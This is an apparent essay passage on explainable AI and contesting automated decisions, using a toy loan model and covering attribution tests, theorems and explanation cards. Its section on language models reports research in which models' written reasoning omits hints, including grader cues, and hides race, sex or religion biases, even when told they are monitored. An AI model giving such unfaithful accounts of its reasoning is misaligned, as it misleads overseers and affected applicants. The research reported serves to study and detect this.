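Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that setting neurons to zero can mislead about what they store. A small model answered questions such as which of two cities is the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the activations they have for other capital questions, the answer hardly changed, because those activations are nearly the same whichever country the question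 is about. The model relies on these neurons, but they store nothing specific to one capital, such as Paris. The conclusion depends on whether one compares the neurons' activations with zero or with their usual values, just as a feature attribution depends on the reference.

### Faithful accounts and short ones

For the toy lender, the four scores in the first table fully and accurately describe how the model treats these values of income and debt, whether it is model A, D or E. Neither the interaction nor the correlation prevents the bank from producing them. But when a technique compresses the four scores into two attributions of −0.10 each, those attributions no longer show whether the effects add up or depend on each other. With twenty inputs, the full table would have more than a million rows, so some compression is unavoidable.

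The same thing happens on a larger scale inside a network. Even after pruning, an attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes to a tenth, losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. They call their published diagrams simplified stories of an already partial understanding. An employer could not send a rejected candidate the full graph, and the simplified diagram might omit what mattered in her case.

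But a short statement can also be exact if it claims less. "With a debt of 5,000 euros and the same income, we would have approved the loan" is true under models A, D and E. It doesn't divide the blame between income and debt or mention neurons. An employer can similarly remove the employment gap from a CV, leave the rest unchanged and run the network again. The new result shows whether the gap made a difference, however many neurons the network used to represent it. It does not show whether the network treated the gap as a sign of unreliability or of having children. To find that out, someone would still have to examine the inside of the network.

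## How far explanations reveal what the model does

The fourth premise of the sceptical argument is that post-hoc techniques describe a network's behaviour but do not recover reasons. If a reason is whatever in the calculation made the difference to the applicant's result, a correct description of behaviour may be all she needs, provided she knows how far it applies. Researchers have devised tests of whether explanations are correct and, more recently, have proved limits on what anyone can conclude from them.

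### Deleting features

Researchers can test an explanation by removing the features it names and measuring how much the model's score changes. Shanklin and colleagues compare three measures of this kind. Comprehensiveness is the change in score when the tester removes the named features, and a larger change indicates a better explanation. Sufficiency is the change when the tester keeps only those features, and a smaller change is better. Infidelity compares the change in score that an attribution predicts with the actual change when the tester alters the inputs. The three measures can rank the same two explanations differently.

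Comprehensiveness measures whether the features named in an explanation were necessary for the score, and sufficiency measures whether they were enough to produce it. Suppose the bank in the toy lender example explains the refusal by the applicant's income alone, and the tester removes a feature by substituting the reference person's value. Model D gives 0.40 only to people who have both a low income and a high debt. Removing her income raises her score to 0.60, the largest change possible, so the explanation does perfectly on comprehensiveness. Keeping only her income also gives 0.60, as far as possible from her real score of 0.40, so the explanation does as badly as possible on sufficiency. Both results would be reversed for a model that gives 0.40 to anyone who has either a low income or a high debt.

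Deleting a feature also creates an artificial applicant record, and the network may react more to how unusual the record is than to the missing feature. Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed retraining the model without the features being tested. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, object that people who need explanations often have no access to the model. Retraining also produces a different model from the one that refused the applicant. If income and debt rise and fall together, the new model can do just as well without debt by relying on income, and debt will look irrelevant even if the old model used nothing else.

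*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports Tomsett and colleagues' finding that several popular measures of faithfulness agree only weakly. The technique that ranks first on one measure often ranks last on another, and some results depend heavily on settings that the measure's inventors did not document. A single good result is therefore weak evidence that a bank's explanations are faithful, especially if the bank chose the measure.

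### Planting a known answer

With model A, anyone can compare an explanation with the formula. Researchers can make a similar comparison for a network by building a task in which they know what the network has to use. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put two objects into each image, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The saliency maps highlighted the object that determined each network's answer.

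This is good evidence that the techniques can work, but weaker evidence about a particular loan refusal. The researchers chose a task with a clear answer, and there may not be one for a network trained on twenty correlated facts about borrowers. Krishna and colleagues point out that in most real applications nobody has a true answer to compare an explanation with.

### Randomising the weights

A test from 2018 can check an explanation without knowing the correct one. If someone replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, the explanation should change. The imagined letter that cited the applicant's short employment history would fail this test, because the bank could send the same letter whatever the model's coefficients were.

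In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied the test to techniques for images. They took Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photos, and randomised its weights in 17 stages from the output back to the input, drawing new saliency maps at each stage. They ran the same test on smaller networks for digits and clothing. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but could only guess on new images, so a map that explains what a network has learned should look different for them than for networks trained on the correct labels.

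Maps based on plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while calculating the gradient, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in an image without a trained model.

In integrated gradients maps for a photo of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several stages of randomising the network. But when the researchers considered whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, the similarity to the original map disappeared almost as soon as randomisation began. The technique multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the picture remains visible in the map regardless of what the network has learned. Someone judging by eye could therefore mistake a randomised network's map for a sensible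 explanation.

That warning about judging by eye has held up better than the verdicts on particular techniques. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the result depended on the task, and guided backpropagation passed when the images contained a planted answer. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network less smooth, which adds noise to its gradients. A map might then change for reasons unrelated to what the network had learned. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a technique can also fail even though it uses the weights. Failing the test is therefore a reason to suspect a technique but does not prove it wrong. Passing shows only that an explanation depends on the model, which does not make it a correct description.

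### When techniques disagree

If no test is decisive, one might run several techniques and trust what they agree on. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 22 said they almost always use more than one technique for the same prediction. Twenty-one had often seen the techniques disagree. One had seen two explanations disagree about whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusing a loan.

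The researchers then compared six techniques, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets:

- On records of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of techniques ranked the features of some defendants in roughly opposite orders. The model was a neural network.
- On German credit data with twenty features, the techniques generally disagreed more.
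- On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same position.
- On photos, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of slightly altered copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001 when compared pixel by pixel.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite technique, or did not know what to do.

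Some of this disagreement is less alarming than it looks, because the techniques measure different things. On the defendants' data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with a technique that multiplies each gradient by the input, but techniques from one pair strongly disagreed with those from the other. The earlier calculations for model A show the same difference. Its gradient puts debt first, while integrated gradients rank income and debt equally or put income first, depending on the starting point. Because we know everything about model A, we can tell that all three results are correct.

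An applicant who receives one list of features still does not know what it measures, and the bank can choose which list to send. Repeated runs of a single technique can also disagree. Later researchers tried to reduce the conflict between techniques by changing the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) made agreement between techniques one of the goals of training. A bank may then face fewer difficult questions, but two techniques can agree and both be wrong. One ranking also cannot describe several equally good models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves with a computer-checked argument that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are correlated. Toy models B and C illustrate the problem, since income counts more in one and debt in the other.

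### What an explanation rules out

"Your score was 0.40" is a perfectly faithful statement about the model, but an applicant who already knows her score learns nothing from it. Günther and colleagues therefore look at what a person can rule out after receiving an explanation. Their paper *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, first posted in August 2025 and revised on 30 November 2026, sets out the idea in four steps:

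1. Start with all the models the person considers possible, given what she knows. She may know, for example, that the bank uses a linear formula.
2. Keep the models that give her the score she received. Call this set P, for prediction.
3. From these, keep the models that would also have produced the explanation she received. Call this set E, for explanation.
4. Draw a random sample S of other people, and list every combination of scores that the models in P could give them. Do the same for E.

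The explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a sample for which the second list is shorter:

Pr(E|S ⊊ P|S) > 0

Here E|S is the list of score combinations that the models in E can produce on the sample S, and ⊊ means that the other list contains everything in this one and at least one more entry. If the two lists are the same for practically every sample of every size, she has learned nothing from the explanation about how the model treats anyone else.

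Suppose the applicant knows that the model is linear. Her score of 0.40 fits models A and B and infinitely many others. If the bank explains the score by adding that the gradient is 0.01 for income and −0.02 for debt, only model A remains, and she can calculate everyone's score.

If she does not know that the model is linear, the same two numbers may be useless to her. On a graph of score against income for a person with a debt of 10, the curve has a height of 0.40 and a slope of 0.01 per thousand euros at an income of 30. A straight line would reach 0.50 at an income of 40. But a curve can have this slope at 30 and bend immediately afterwards, so it could have any height at 40.

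This changes if she knows how sharply the curve can bend. Suppose the slope changes by at most β for each further thousand euros of income. Then at an income of 30 + h, the score differs from the straight line by at most

β × h² / 2

With β = 0.0004, the score at an income of 40 is between 0.48 and 0.52, so she cannot tell whether she would get the loan. At an income of 50 it is between 0.52 and 0.68, so she would certainly get it. A limit on the slope itself is not enough, because the curve can still change direction abruptly. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients remain uninformative even if the model stays very close to a straight line, since small wiggles can give the curve any slope at a single point.

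They prove similar pairs of results for other techniques, including anchors. An anchor is a rule, such as "people with an income below 35 and a debt above 8 are refused", together with the share of people for whom it holds.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if the person also knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function, even one of limited steepness | the slope is limited and cannot change too quickly |
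| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a limited depth |
| Counterfactual | any continuous function, or a decision tree of any depth | the model's steepness is limited (if she also learns the counterfactual's score), or the tree has a limited depth |

The applicant's exact SHAP values depend only on the average score and on the scores of real or artificial people who share at least one of her feature values. A deep enough tree can give everyone else in a sample any scores without changing those values. More explanations do not help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them.

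Two kinds of explanation are informative even about very complicated models: an anchor without exceptions and a counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest. If a counterfactual is the nearest, the model refuses everyone closer to the applicant. With the first distance measure used earlier, the nearest approved person has an income of 40 and a debt of 10, at a distance of 0.83. Someone with an income of 35 and a debt of 9 is at a distance of 5/12 + 1/4 = 0.67, so the model also refuses that person. In practice, though, search programs find a near counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest.

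### Attributions and guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) reached a related result about whether an attribution can answer a specific question, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score. Their theorem covers techniques whose attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline score, and which treat each feature separately when the model does. SHAP and integrated gradients are two examples.

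Consider two models, and a reference person with an income of 40 and the same debt as the applicant.

| Income (debt stays at 10) | 30 | 32 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score under the first model | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Score under the second model | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Both techniques give income −0.10 and debt zero under either model, because only income differs and the gap is the same. But a raise of 2,000 euros would help her under the first model and hurt her under the second. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs of models exist for any local behaviours a person might want to distinguish, provided that the models can be moderately complicated, as neural networks can. Whatever rule a person uses to read the attribution, their worst-case rates of recognising the two behaviours add up to at most 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

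To see whether this happens with ordinary networks, they trained ten on each of eight datasets, one of them on credit approval. For 20 cases from each dataset, they tried to infer from the attributions whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Inferences from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in accuracy in almost every experiment. Those from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on data in tables, but not on images.

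The experiment is less damaging to SHAP than it seems. Bilodeau and colleagues read a positive attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, a reading they also found in published applications. That reading fails even for model A, as a careful reader would recognize. The applicant's income has an attribution of −0.10 because it is below the reference person's, but raising it would still help her. This explanation fits the finding that integrated gradients generally did better when the starting point was the lowest value of every feature, since nobody can be below that reference. The objection does not apply to the theorem, which holds for every way of reading the numbers.

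Their remedy is to ask a precise question and run the model many times. For example, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether small changes to ten features can move the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and more than 90% of real cases detected. An exact SHAP calculation for ten features with 100 reference people takes 102,400 runs and would not answer that question. But the 20,000 runs are enough only if there is a limit on how steeply the model's output can change, because otherwise the output could jump between tested points.

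### From the theorems to a bank's network

The negative theorems concern what a person can conclude if she knows almost nothing about the model. A bank's network is one particular function, and training may have made it fairly smooth. The results for gradients and LIME on tabular data suggest that this often happens, and Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on such data can be quite simple. But smoothness is not guaranteed. Günther and colleagues give an example using a common type of model, a random forest of 20 decision trees trained on Californian income data. Someone who followed a counterfactual's advice to work longer hours, and then worked slightly longer than it advised, would lose the favourable prediction again. The neuron used earlier is not fully smooth either. Its steepness is limited, but its bending is not, because the slope jumps where the output reaches zero.

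The definition of "informative" is also strict. An anchor that holds for 99% of the people it covers counts as uninformative about deep trees, because for any sample there could be a tree that makes everyone in it an exception. Most people would still rely on such a rule, and Günther and colleagues say they would like to extend their framework from certainty to high probability. The definition is lenient in that an explanation passes even if it restricts only the scores of people in a tiny neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues regard passing as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be useful.

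Under the theorems, an explanation also gains nothing by stating what the model does for one exact combination of values, because a random sample will almost never contain that combination. Yet this may be exactly what someone contesting a decision needs to know. If a clerk entered the wrong debt for an applicant, a counterfactual with the correct figure describes the applicant's exact case, however erratically the model behaves on other inputs. But if the applicant plans to pay off the debt over two years, her age and income will also change, so the outcome depends on how the model treats many other combinations, and the theorems fully apply.

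The fourth premise is partly right. Post-hoc techniques describe the model's behaviour, but a single description often supports fewer conclusions than readers draw from it, because it lacks information about the rest of the model. The bank can collect that information, but the applicant cannot. The theorems for tabular data hold even if the explainer is honest, though they have not yet been extended to text or to language models. An institution with something to hide can also build a model whose explanations always look harmless.

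### Explanation cards

In 2026 Günther and colleagues proposed the card mentioned earlier as a practical solution. On it, the provider states where an explanation holds. With this information, the applicant can learn something about the rest of the model from an explanation that would otherwise reveal nothing about it.

In the earlier loan example, the card also tells the applicant that her housing and any other loans make no difference. It adds that other applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings are refused for the same reason and get the same advice. The researchers prove that for continuous models a counterfactual is informative if it comes with a region around it in which everyone is approved, or a region around the applicant in which the same change works for everyone. A counterfactual with neither region is uninformative, even if the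 provider guarantees that still higher savings would never hurt an application.

They also designed a card for a doctor who uses SHAP to check a model's predictions of heart disease. In one of their examples, raising a patient's age lowered his predicted risk, because the SHAP values of his other features changed as well. A doctor who sees that older patients have higher SHAP values for age would naturally expect the opposite. The card therefore shows the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients. More usefully, it also shows the largest and smallest changes in prediction when a program varies those patients' ages and reruns the model, as in Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy. If these changes are far apart, the doctor knows not to read the SHAP values as the effect of age.

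Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards prevent misunderstandings. A card can also show that an explanation is nearly useless, for example because its region is tiny. For model A, the bank could write a card without extra work: "We approve anyone with an income of at least 40,000 euros and a debt of at most 10,000."

With a network, the bank would have to establish the region by other means. Suppose it can prove that a change of 1,000 euros in income or debt never moves the score by more than 0.02, and it gives the applicant a counterfactual that scores 0.55. The score then stays at 0.50 or higher as long as her income and debt differ from the counterfactual's by no more than 2,500 euros in total. If the bank cannot prove such a limit, it can run the network on thousands of altered files from the region and report how many the network approved. That would be strong evidence,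 though the network could still refuse files in a narrow band between those tested.

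## Explanations that language models give of their own decisions

A language model can give reasons in plain words on request, so an institution using one may see no need for attributions, counterfactuals or cards. Public bodies already use such models to prepare decisions about people, and some of the generated text goes to the officials who decide or into the letters they send.

### Language models in official decisions

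The British Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses two tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the tools. One answers caseworkers' questions about country policy. The other summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview, and all asylum caseworkers have had it since April 2026. In its pilot, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete.

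Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that Home Office specialists have checked 203 summaries since the rollout, roughly three in every thousand, and failed 45 of them. The specialists can fail a summary for contradicting the interview but not for omitting the interview's most important facts, which they score separately. Ministers say caseworkers still read every document. However, the tool saved 23 minutes per case in the pilot by reducing the time spent reading the transcript, so the summary must partly replace that reading. The Home Office doesn't specifically tell claimants that it has used AI, and they can't see the summary.

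Other tools produce text closer to the decision itself. In March 2026, AP (2026) reported that Nevada was introducing a Google-run tool for unemployment benefit appeals, after disappointing accuracy had delayed it. The tool reads hearing transcripts, applies state law and drafts decisions, according to *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent. Officials must verify the drafts.

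Human verification of AI-generated text can miss errors. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports that Canada's immigration department refused Dr Adé, a biomedical researcher, in a letter that described her as having done job tasks she had never performed or mentioned in her application. The letter disclosed that the department had used generative AI and stated that an officer had verified all the generated content.

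### Reasons before and after the answer

Suppose the toy bank gives a language model the applicant's file and asks for a decision with reasons. The model can write the reasons before or after the decision. Researchers call reasoning written before the answer a chain of thought. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, which the user often doesn't see.

The order of the explanation and the decision matters because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A sentence such as "Her debt is a third of her income" can influence the decision only if the model writes it before the decision. If the model writes "refused" first, the explanation that follows is text that fits the file and the refusal, and the model could write the same kind of explanation for a loan officer's decision.

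The reasoning a model writes before its answer isn't a record of its computation either. The model performs a vast number of multiplications to produce each token, and the text preserves only the token. Later tokens can also depend on anything in the file, including facts that the reasoning never mentions. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested models with meaningless filler text in place of reasoning. The filler raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Flash on one task from 51.0% to 61.7%, though several other models gained much less. Because the filler contained no readable reasoning, the computation that improved the answers happened inside the network.

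### Hints that go unmentioned

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models questions with a hidden cue, for example by arranging the worked examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the cues systematically changed the models' answers but that the written reasoning did not mention them. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that its influence on the answer varied greatly from task to task.

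Anthropic repeated the hidden-cue test on reasoning models in 2025. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint and selected the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%.

Young then tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions. The hints, which always pointed to a wrong answer, changed the model's answer in 10,276 runs. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those runs. This rate varied with the kind of hint and with the model, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

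| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

The first two resemble things that a loan file might well contain, such as an earlier refusal or a senior colleague's opinion.

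These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. When the responses in Young's test were classified a second way, the overall rate was 82.6% rather than 69.7%.

The gap between the reasoning and the final answer was larger. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A refused applicant would normally receive only the final answer, so she could miss an influence that the bank could find in its logs.

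In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, questions with cues about the user's preferences, such as political views. The cues appeared either in the user's message or in a document returned by a software tool, and they either stated the preference or left the model to infer it. When the answer followed the preference, the reasoning of all 15 models recorded the decision to do so less often if the cue came from a document, and less often if the model had to infer the preference. Telling the models that their reasoning would be monitored did not reliably make them record the decision more often.

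The experiment concerned flattering a user rather than judging an applicant, but the models disclosed least under conditions that may also arise in screening applications. A screening system may retrieve applications as documents, and it may have to infer a candidate's sex or ethnic origin from a name or a club membership.

### Race, sex and religion

Experiments on decisions about people have found the same omission. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés and changed only the details that indicated race or sex, such as the name. All the prompts told the models not to discriminate, which largely worked when the prompts were otherwise plain. When the prompts also described a real company's culture or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates for otherwise identical résumés differed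 by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

Karvonen and Marks then searched the written reasoning of biased models for mentions of race or sex and found none. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, which had reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic details changed. Its reasoning never mentioned those details.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for traits that affect a model's decisions but seldom appear in its reasoning. Their program has one language model suggest traits that might affect a decision, then writes two versions of each application that differ in one trait. It reports a trait if the approval rates differ by more than chance would explain and the tested model's reasoning cites the trait in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. They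 used hiring, university admissions and 2,500 artificial loan applications to test seven models: Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4.

On the loan applications, five models favoured women without citing sex as a reason. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than others, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair, the applications differed only by a sentence about religious affiliation. In its reasoning, the model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it refused the loan, but as outweighed by his creditworthiness when it approved the loan.

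The effects were modest, between 1.5 and 6 percentage points, and the loan and admissions applications were artificial. Newer models may also behave differently. The direction of the bias varies too. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports conflicting findings on sex and suggests that how the task is framed may explain them. But whichever group benefits, equally qualified people outside it have worse odds, and their letters would not include the reason.

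A model's mention of a trait doesn't show whether the trait affected its decision. Grok 4.1 Fast often remarked on applicants' likely ethnic origin and then called it irrelevant to the loan. The program counted such remarks as disclosure and dropped the trait from its results.

A human reviewer may not correct the bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with a simulated AI whose recommendations favored certain races. The participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time.

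### The same file, a different answer

Model A gives the applicant 0.40 every time. A language model's weights are also fixed after training, but it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This step is called sampling.

Suppose the bank's language model starts its reasoning with the applicant's debt in 60% of runs and with her income in the other 40%. It refuses her in 90% of the runs that start with debt and 40% of those that start with income. She therefore has a 54% chance (0.6 × 0.9) of a refusal whose reasoning starts with her debt and a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) of one whose reasoning starts with her income, which makes her overall chance of refusal 70%.

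A setting called temperature controls how randomly the program picks each token. The program raises each probability to the power of 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. With T = 0.5, the 0.60 and 0.40 become 0.69 and 0.31. As T approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so this model would always start with the debt and refuse. Not every provider offers the setting. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rejects it.

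Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero. A server handles many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add up long sums, which alters the rounding, as it does in training. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this tiny difference can change which one the program picks, and the rest of the output continues from different text. In a September 2025 article that Willison (2025) quotes, the company Thinking Machines Lab identified varying server load as the main reason nearly all language model services give inconsistent answers. Its test produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). With code that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all the outputs matched, but speed fell by about 34%.

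So the applicant's result could depend on how busy the server was. In a description published by NASCIO (2025), an association of state technology officials, Nevada promises that its appeals tool will help apply the law more consistently. Such a tool can do that only if someone has controlled both sources of variation, or at least measured how often a second run on the same case gives a different draft.

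The variation also complicates the simple what-if query. If the bank removes a sentence from the file and the decision changes, the sentence may have mattered, or the program may just have drawn different tokens. To tell which, the bank has to run both versions many times and compare the refusal rates. With 100 runs of each and a true refusal rate of 70% for both, the two rates would differ by about five percentage points on average through chance alone, as much as most of the biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found. They could detect those biases only by combining hundreds or thousands of applications. A single flipped pair, like the one about religion, is weak evidence about that one applicant.

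### What written reasons are good for

Anyone with the file can check a written reason against it. Dr Adé did not need access to the model to see that the letter described someone else's job. Canada sends many refused applicants the officer's notes on the decision (Government of Canada, *Explaining application refusals*), which makes such checks easier. If the toy bank's letter says that a debt of 10,000 euros is too high for an income of 30,000, the applicant can check both figures, and a reviewer can check whether the bank's policy contains such a limit. The reason may be valid even if it did not cause the refusal, as with the legal grounds given by Felten's judge with the sore knee.

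But this check covers only what the text contains. In the example about religion, both accounts cited the applicant's real debt ratio, and a reviewer who read only one of them would have found nothing wrong. The inconsistency appeared only when the researchers changed one sentence and compared the results.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes what the hint experiments prove, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider an answer and then work out a sound argument for it, and that argument could accurately describe those later steps. This defence is reasonable for an exam question, but much weaker when the omitted factor is an applicant's religion, because that is what she would most need to know.

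Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model cannot do the task without it. Arcuschin and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues (2025), who argue that a model needs its chain of thought to reach the answer on sufficiently complex tasks. Karvonen and Marks suspect that reasoning is more faithful on demanding problems than in résumé screening, where a model can easily produce a plausible justification for either decision. Asking for reasoning can also improve the decision. In one of Karvonen and Marks's settings, it removed the racial bias that appeared when models answered only yes or no, but the bias returned when the prompt asked for the top 10% of candidates.

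A loan decision can belong to either group. If the model has to add up a year of bank statements to work out what the applicant can afford, it may need to write down intermediate totals. The bank can test whether these matter with the method that Lanham and colleagues used. The bank changes one total, lets the model continue from there and repeats this many times. If the refusal rate stays the same, the model was not relying on that total. If the rate changes, the total contributed to the decision, though the applicant's name may have contributed too.

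## What an affected person can do with an explanation

The best-known philosophical defence of a right to explanation rests on how an explanation helps the person who receives it.

### Self-advocacy and its critics

In 2022 the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued that people have a right to explanation because they need it for informed self-advocacy, which means standing up for their interests within institutions that make decisions about them. As *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* presents her view, self-advocacy includes navigating society's rules to reach one's goals, and the ability to contest decisions is central to it. Her account therefore supports both recourse and contestation.

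One of her cases is Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for low-skill service jobs. The employers' algorithm used a personality test, and his rejection led to a discrimination lawsuit. Behm had reports from earlier jobs showing that his illness had not affected his work, but they were no use as evidence until somebody connected the test with the rejection.

Taylor, and Karlan and Kugelberg, object that such a right requires more transparency from institutions than anyone expects of service companies, public policy or even good science. Grote and Paulo doubt that lay people could use an algorithmic explanation, because reading one correctly takes statistical training and knowledge of the field. Others accept the right but think self-advocacy alone cannot establish it.

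Among the critics, Taylor would instead assess models' effects on society, while Grote and Paulo prefer something like the approval of medicines, with independent institutions establishing that a model is safe. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, which Grote later co-wrote, objects that these alternatives leave out the person's own agency. The alternatives also miss some errors, since an approved model can still refuse a borrower whose file gives the wrong debt.

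American law has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s, whether a person or an algorithm made the decision, so the complaint that algorithms face a stricter standard than people is weak in lending. The doubt about whether lay people can understand explanations is more serious. How serious depends on what went wrong, because an applicant can spot some errors at a glance but would need an expert to find others.

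### Wrong data and wrong arithmetic

Suppose the applicant in the toy example owes 4,000 euros, but the bank's file says 10,000. Model A gave her 0.40. With the right figure, it would have given her 0.30 − 0.08 + 0.30 = 0.52, and she would have got the loan. Whether she finds out depends on what the bank tells her.

| What the letter says | What she can work out |
|---|---|
| "We used an income of 30,000 euros and a debt of 10,000." | The debt is wrong. |
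| "With a debt of 5,000 euros we would have approved the loan." | She owes less than that, so something is wrong. |
| "With an income of 40,000 euros we would have approved the loan." | Nothing. |
| "Your income and your debt each lowered your score by 0.10." | Probably nothing, since she does have a debt. |
| The same, "compared with someone who earns 40,000 euros and owes 5,000" | She owes less than this person, so her debt should have raised her score. |

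Every letter accurately describes what model A did with the file. The letter about income does the most damage, because she may spend a year looking for a better-paid job when, with her real debt, an income of 28,000 euros would have been enough. The earlier distance calculations showed that the variation in other customers' debts can affect which counterfactual she gets and her chance of discovering a typing error.

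*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* discusses a mortgage applicant called Aisha, whose debt-to-income ratio is recorded as higher than it really is. Such errors are more or less random, so no rule for choosing counterfactuals will reliably expose them. The paper proposes showing her the record, letting her correct it and running the application again.

Freiesleben and colleagues point out that an applicant refused by a bank normally knows only the data she entered. The bank takes other data from its own databases or from public records, and this data may belong to someone else with the same name. If she can prove that a figure is wrong, and the bank's own model approves her with the correct one, they argue that the bank cannot defend the refusal without casting doubt on the model. She is in a strong position because she does not have to prove anything about the model's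 quality.

A mistake in the program is harder to see from outside. Suppose her debt is correctly listed as 4,000 euros, but someone typed 0.03 instead of 0.02 as the weight for debt. She scores 0.30 − 0.12 + 0.30 = 0.48, and the bank refuses her. The list of data contains no errors. From a counterfactual she learns that a debt of 3,300 euros would have been low enough. That is true of the program the bank used, but she cannot know that the figure should have been 5,000. An attribution would reproduce the mistake too.

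The bank can find this error by recalculating her score with the version of the model that its engineers approved, but she can only ask the bank to do so. She has a better chance of finding a mistake in an input to the model, such as Aisha's ratio, because she can do the division herself if the letter includes that figure.

### A factor that should not count

How much an explanation helps someone contest a decision depends partly on what else that person can prove. Behm had to establish the counterfactual that he would have got an interview with a better result in the personality test. Otherwise, he could hardly claim that the test was why he did not get the job. He also had to show that his illness explained the result and did not matter for the work. A candidate with the same result and the same counterfactual, but without Behm's good reports from earlier jobs, might have had no case.

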